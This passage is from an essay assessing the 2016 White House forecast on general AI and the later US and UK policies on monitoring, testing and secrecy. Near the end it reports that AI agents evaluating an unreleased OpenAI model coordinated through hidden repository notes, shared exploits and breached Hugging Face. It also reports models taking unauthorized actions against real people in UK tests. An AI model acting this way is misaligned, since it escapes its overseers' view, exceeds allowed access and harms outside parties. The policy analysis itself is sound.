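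The reviews also do not show that long-range forecasting of technology is hopeless. Grace and colleagues note that experts on politics have done worse than simple statistical rules, but that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods. By 2016, AI performance showed some of the same regularity. The Council could have asked someone to extend those trends and state a probability, then compared the result with the surveys. Its report recommends monitoring AI with repeated surveys and prediction markets, so it is a little strange that its own forecast seems to have used neither.

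There is good evidence that officials can forecast well under the right conditions. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened. The analysts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was hedging more than their accuracy warranted.

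The Canadian analysts made many forecasts over much shorter periods and could find out fairly soon whether they were right. The White House made one forecast about something that had never happened, so the Canadian results are weak evidence of how far to trust it. They do suggest that working for a government was not the problem. The Canadian forecasts also included numbers. A number would have been easy to add to the White House's judgment, and would have made it much easier to compare with the 10 percent that researchers were giving in the same months.

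## What governments did with the judgments

The White House's 2016 forecast was close to what AI researchers were saying that summer, so it was defensible whatever happens by 2036. It could still do harm if the government relied on it and did not notice when the evidence changed. Officials in 2016 believed that very little depended on the forecast, and if they were right, it would do little harm even if it proved wrong.

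### The argument that the date hardly mattered

The National Science and Technology Council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy." It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near-to-medium term whether or not those fears were justified, and that work on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to handle more extreme ones later. The Council also wanted research on longer-term capabilities, and thought it prudent to give some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence.

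This approach has considerable advantages. An agency that learns to investigate failures of self-driving cars will have engineers and procedures that are useful for more capable machines, and people who disagree completely about what AI will be like in 2036 can still agree to fund it.

However, the argument covers whether the fears are justified but not when they might come true. If superintelligent machines are dangerous, a government that starts with today's problems and lets its expertise grow has time to prepare if the machines are 50 years away, but may run out of time if they are 10 years away. The argument was supposed to make forecasts of their arrival unimportant, but it still depends on them.

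A simple calculation shows how much the forecast matters. Suppose a policy costs c and brings a benefit b only if general AI arrives within 20 years, which has probability p. The policy is worth adopting if

p × b > c, or b / c > 1 / p

| Chance of general AI within 20 years | How many times its cost the benefit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% (bottom of the "very unlikely" range) | 20 |
| 12.5% (middle of the range) | 8 |
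| 20% (top of the range) | 5 |
| 41% (estimate from the survey the Council cited) | 2.4 |

Someone who puts the probability at 12.5 percent and someone who puts it at 41 percent will disagree only about policies whose benefit is between 2.4 and 8 times their cost. Both will support a policy that is worth its cost even without general AI, such as better computer security, and one that would prevent a harm 100 times its cost. The Council's claim is true if few policies fall in that range. Nobody has measured how many do, but the claim is more plausible than it first sounds.

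The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. A government that thinks general AI is probably distant can put off an expensive policy and adopt it later if the signs change. This is often the cheapest course, but it works only if somebody is watching for the signs and there is still time to act on them. The Council recommended such monitoring, and its case for leaving policy alone depended on how well the monitoring was done.

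### When the other policies came

In 2016, someone who expected general AI by about 2030 would have wanted several policies that the American and British governments mostly adopted much later.

| Policy | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of advanced models | Institute announced in November 2023, voluntary agreements from 2024 | Institute announced in November 2023 |
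| Duty to share safety test results | October 2023, repealed January 2025 | Voluntary only |
| Support for safety research | A research priority since October 2016 | £100 million for a taskforce, April 2023 |
| Security of advanced AI | Defense act, December 2025 | Voluntary code, January 2025 |
| Incident reporting by AI developers | California, January 2026; New York, January 2027 | No dedicated law |

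Testing began about seven years after the forecast and a year after ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the first two agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

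The stricter approach lasted less than 15 months. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026). President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make reviews of advanced AI mandatory through the Energy Department, but Congress has not passed it.

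Trump returned to the subject on June 2, 2026, with the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In practice, the administration has sometimes gone further. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

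Safety research is the best example in the Council's favor. The 2016 research plan already included a strategy on the safety and security of AI, which someone who expected general AI sooner would also have wanted, though they would have disagreed with the officials about how much to fund. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and presumably very little of that went to research on controlling machines as capable as people.

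The Council's defenders can also point to the reasons behind the later policies. Under the June 2026 order, whether a model needs review depends on its cyber capabilities, not its closeness to general AI. Officials were responding to something models could already do, which is how the Council thought policy should develop. But a government that waits for a danger to appear has to build its defenses while the danger is growing, and a shorter timeline would have been a reason to start earlier.

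### Whether 2016 was too early

The best reply to this criticism is that there was almost nothing to test in 2016. Google researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design behind today's leading models. A testing institute would have spent its first years on programs that played Go or labeled photographs, and few of its methods would have been useful for a model that writes software and uses the internet. Leading researchers told the Council there was "no clear path toward General AI," so officials could not have known which systems to regulate.

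Early action might also have been misdirected. A safety program based on JASON's view of general AI as a small, separate research area would have missed the companies that came closest to it. Regulators who watched for the Council's housecleaning robot would also have focused on the wrong thing.

Laws are also hard to correct. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on AI in the annual defense bill, warn that standards set by legislation can quickly go out of date. Early rules might also have favored large companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller developers make that complaint about the 2026 arrangements.

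These are strong reasons not to have written detailed rules in 2016, but much weaker reasons not to have hired people to follow the subject. Ten specialists at $300,000 each would have cost $3 million a year, less than 0.3 percent of what the government was spending on AI research. Their early work might have been mostly useless, but by 2020 they could have tested GPT-3, three years before either country had an institute to do such testing.

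Recent accidents suggest that learning to test AI models takes a long time. Nolan reports that in July 2026 two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. It is now building better network controls and real-time monitoring. Starting earlier might have helped, though models like these did not exist in 2016 to practice on.

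### What happened to Recommendations 10 to 12

Three of the National Science and Technology Council's recommendations would have set up the monitoring that its argument depended on. Recommendation 10 asked the subcommittee that had developed the report to monitor AI, brief senior officials regularly, especially about milestones, and update the list of milestones as knowledge advanced. Recommendation 11 asked the government to monitor AI in other countries. Recommendation 12 asked companies to keep the government informed, including about how likely they were to reach a milestone soon.

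The subcommittee would have had something to report almost at once, since in November 2016 Google described a translation system that came close to one of the milestones. But the Obama administration had only 100 days left when it published the recommendations, so nearly all the work was left to its successor.

By June 2018 the Trump administration had created a Select Committee on AI, made up of senior research officials. The old subcommittee became the new committee's "implementation arm." NITRD described the subcommittee as "recently reconstituted," which suggests that it had lapsed, or at least become inactive, after the change of administration.

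The Select Committee's charter from the National Science and Technology Council lists five functions, which concern planning research, setting priorities, encouraging agency programs, improving access to data and computing, and coordinating with other committees. They do not include watching for milestones, the job described in Recommendation 10. Interest in general AI continued in Washington, however. On June 26, 2018, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing partly to understand how narrow AI differs from general AI.

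The documents that followed were mainly about the government's own research. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) reports that the committee discussed how to track agencies' progress on the 2016 research plan at its second meeting. The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) set priorities for federal investment, and NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* described what agencies had done to meet them. The Biden administration's 2023 update kept the eight strategies of 2019 and added one on international cooperation. The White House's archived page, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a body that sets and coordinates research priorities. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for another research plan.

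A search of the public record found no milestone report by the subcommittee, but it may still have written one. The Council asked it only to consider reporting to the public, and a memo to senior officials might never have been made public. The charter is better evidence that the work stopped, because it shows what the new administration wanted these committees to do.

New administrations drop their predecessors' projects for many reasons, but this one kept most of the research plan. EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) counts seven strategies carried over from 2016, and *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a book chapter critical of the administration, calls the later plan essentially the same as Obama's. The difference may be that agencies and universities defend research funding, while almost nobody defends a committee that writes memos about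 milestones. This is a simpler explanation than the long timeline, although officials who think general AI is decades away do have little reason to ask about it every few months.

The government did more to follow Recommendation 11. The National Security Commission on AI studied China at length, and intelligence agencies have probably done so in classified work. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

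Recommendation 12 came closest to being policy under Biden's order, which required companies to share test results. The 2026 arrangement is voluntary and comes late in a model's development. According to Nolan, officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The Council had wanted governments to know about milestones in advance, but a government that first examines a nearly finished model learns of them only after they have passed.

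The safety institutes have partly filled the gap. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used two years of tests to describe how quickly models were improving. Although it came nine years later and from another country, it is the closest match to the reports the Council wanted.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The U.S. Congress eventually gave a similar job to the Defense Department. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the defense authorization act, became law on December 18, 2025. It required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, by April 1, 2026.

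Two of the committee's duties closely resemble the recommendations of 2016. It must analyze where AI is heading over several time horizons, including technologies that could lead to general AI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing general AI. It must also write policies for systems more advanced than any that exist, and consider how people could override those systems. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on December 31, 2027.

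The law takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from an earlier defense act but does not define general AI, which is harder to define. It also doesn't require dates or probabilities, so the committee could comply fully and still produce a forecast that nobody can score.

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department had created the committee or that the committee had met. The department does not have to announce either step, so the lack of public evidence may mean little. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the department for a briefing on its plans. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and may leave most of the work to subordinates with less authority.

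The department's leaders may not welcome reasons to slow down, either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This policy judgment gives no date for general AI, but a committee that expects very capable systems soon would have to ask whether the judgment still holds for them.

The same defense act has two other sections on security, according to Lawfare. One requires security standards for AI the department buys, and the other requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. Someone worried about general AI in 2016 would have wanted both, although the guidance does not bind every AI company.

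Like Congress, the White House has created a new body. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. Companies that train advanced models agreed to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. Five days later, CBS News reported that Trump was forming a "Super Intelligence Force." The force is meant to put the accord into practice, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). However, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority.

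On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The order renamed software the government already owns and was not a judgment about timelines. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. In 2016 the government used "super-intelligent" for machines that might be generations away, so anyone comparing official documents from the two periods will have to check what the writers meant.

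### The warning about secrecy

The National Science and Technology Council noted that academics and commercial laboratories did most basic AI research in 2016 and regularly published their findings. It warned that if competition made companies more secretive, progress might become harder to monitor and public concern might grow. The warning was conditional and gave no probability, so it has no Brier score, but it has aged better than the forecast about general AI.

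That condition has since been met. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety, though it had described GPT-3 in detail three years earlier. Companies also use some models internally before the public knows they exist. Nolan calls this a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI and illustrates it with a case from 2026. In early May, AI agents that OpenAI was using to evaluate an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They went on to share partial exploits and divide up the work, and the incident ended with a breach of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers gave a detailed account at a conference in August, about three months after the behavior began.

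How much such a delay hides depends on how fast AI is improving. At METR's latest estimate, AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If a company kept a model to itself for six months, and internal models improved at that rate, the best public model would be behind by a factor of

2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the doubling time were a year, the factor would be only 1.4. Real delays vary, and the trend may not hold inside companies, but the same secrecy matters more now than it would have in a slower period.

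Progress is still visible despite the secrecy. Companies have strong reasons to announce what their models can do, and because Anthropic released its November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify it the next day. It is harder to find out how companies built their models, what the next ones can do and how much AI is speeding up their research. METR examined the speedup at Anthropic, but the company's redactions keep outsiders from checking the result properly.

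The Council did not mention that the government might become secretive too. Under the June 2026 order, officials use a classified process to decide which models need review. In August the administration agreed on a framework with leading companies and chose not to publish it. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, as saying that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, objected to what he called a licensing regime made behind closed doors. The Council's prediction about public concern looks fairly good, since people on both sides of the regulation debate object to the secrecy.

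Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a published test for dangerous hacking skills could help hackers or let companies train their models to pass. It also means the government may now know more about unreleased models than it did in 2023, even though the public does not. But officials still depend on companies to volunteer, and the framework reportedly leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. This omission matters less for monitoring because outsiders can test those models themselves once they are available.

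State laws have done more to force disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the requirements in California and New York. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. California's law also covers unreleased models, since large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are about danger, so a company could comply without disclosing that it was close to general AI.
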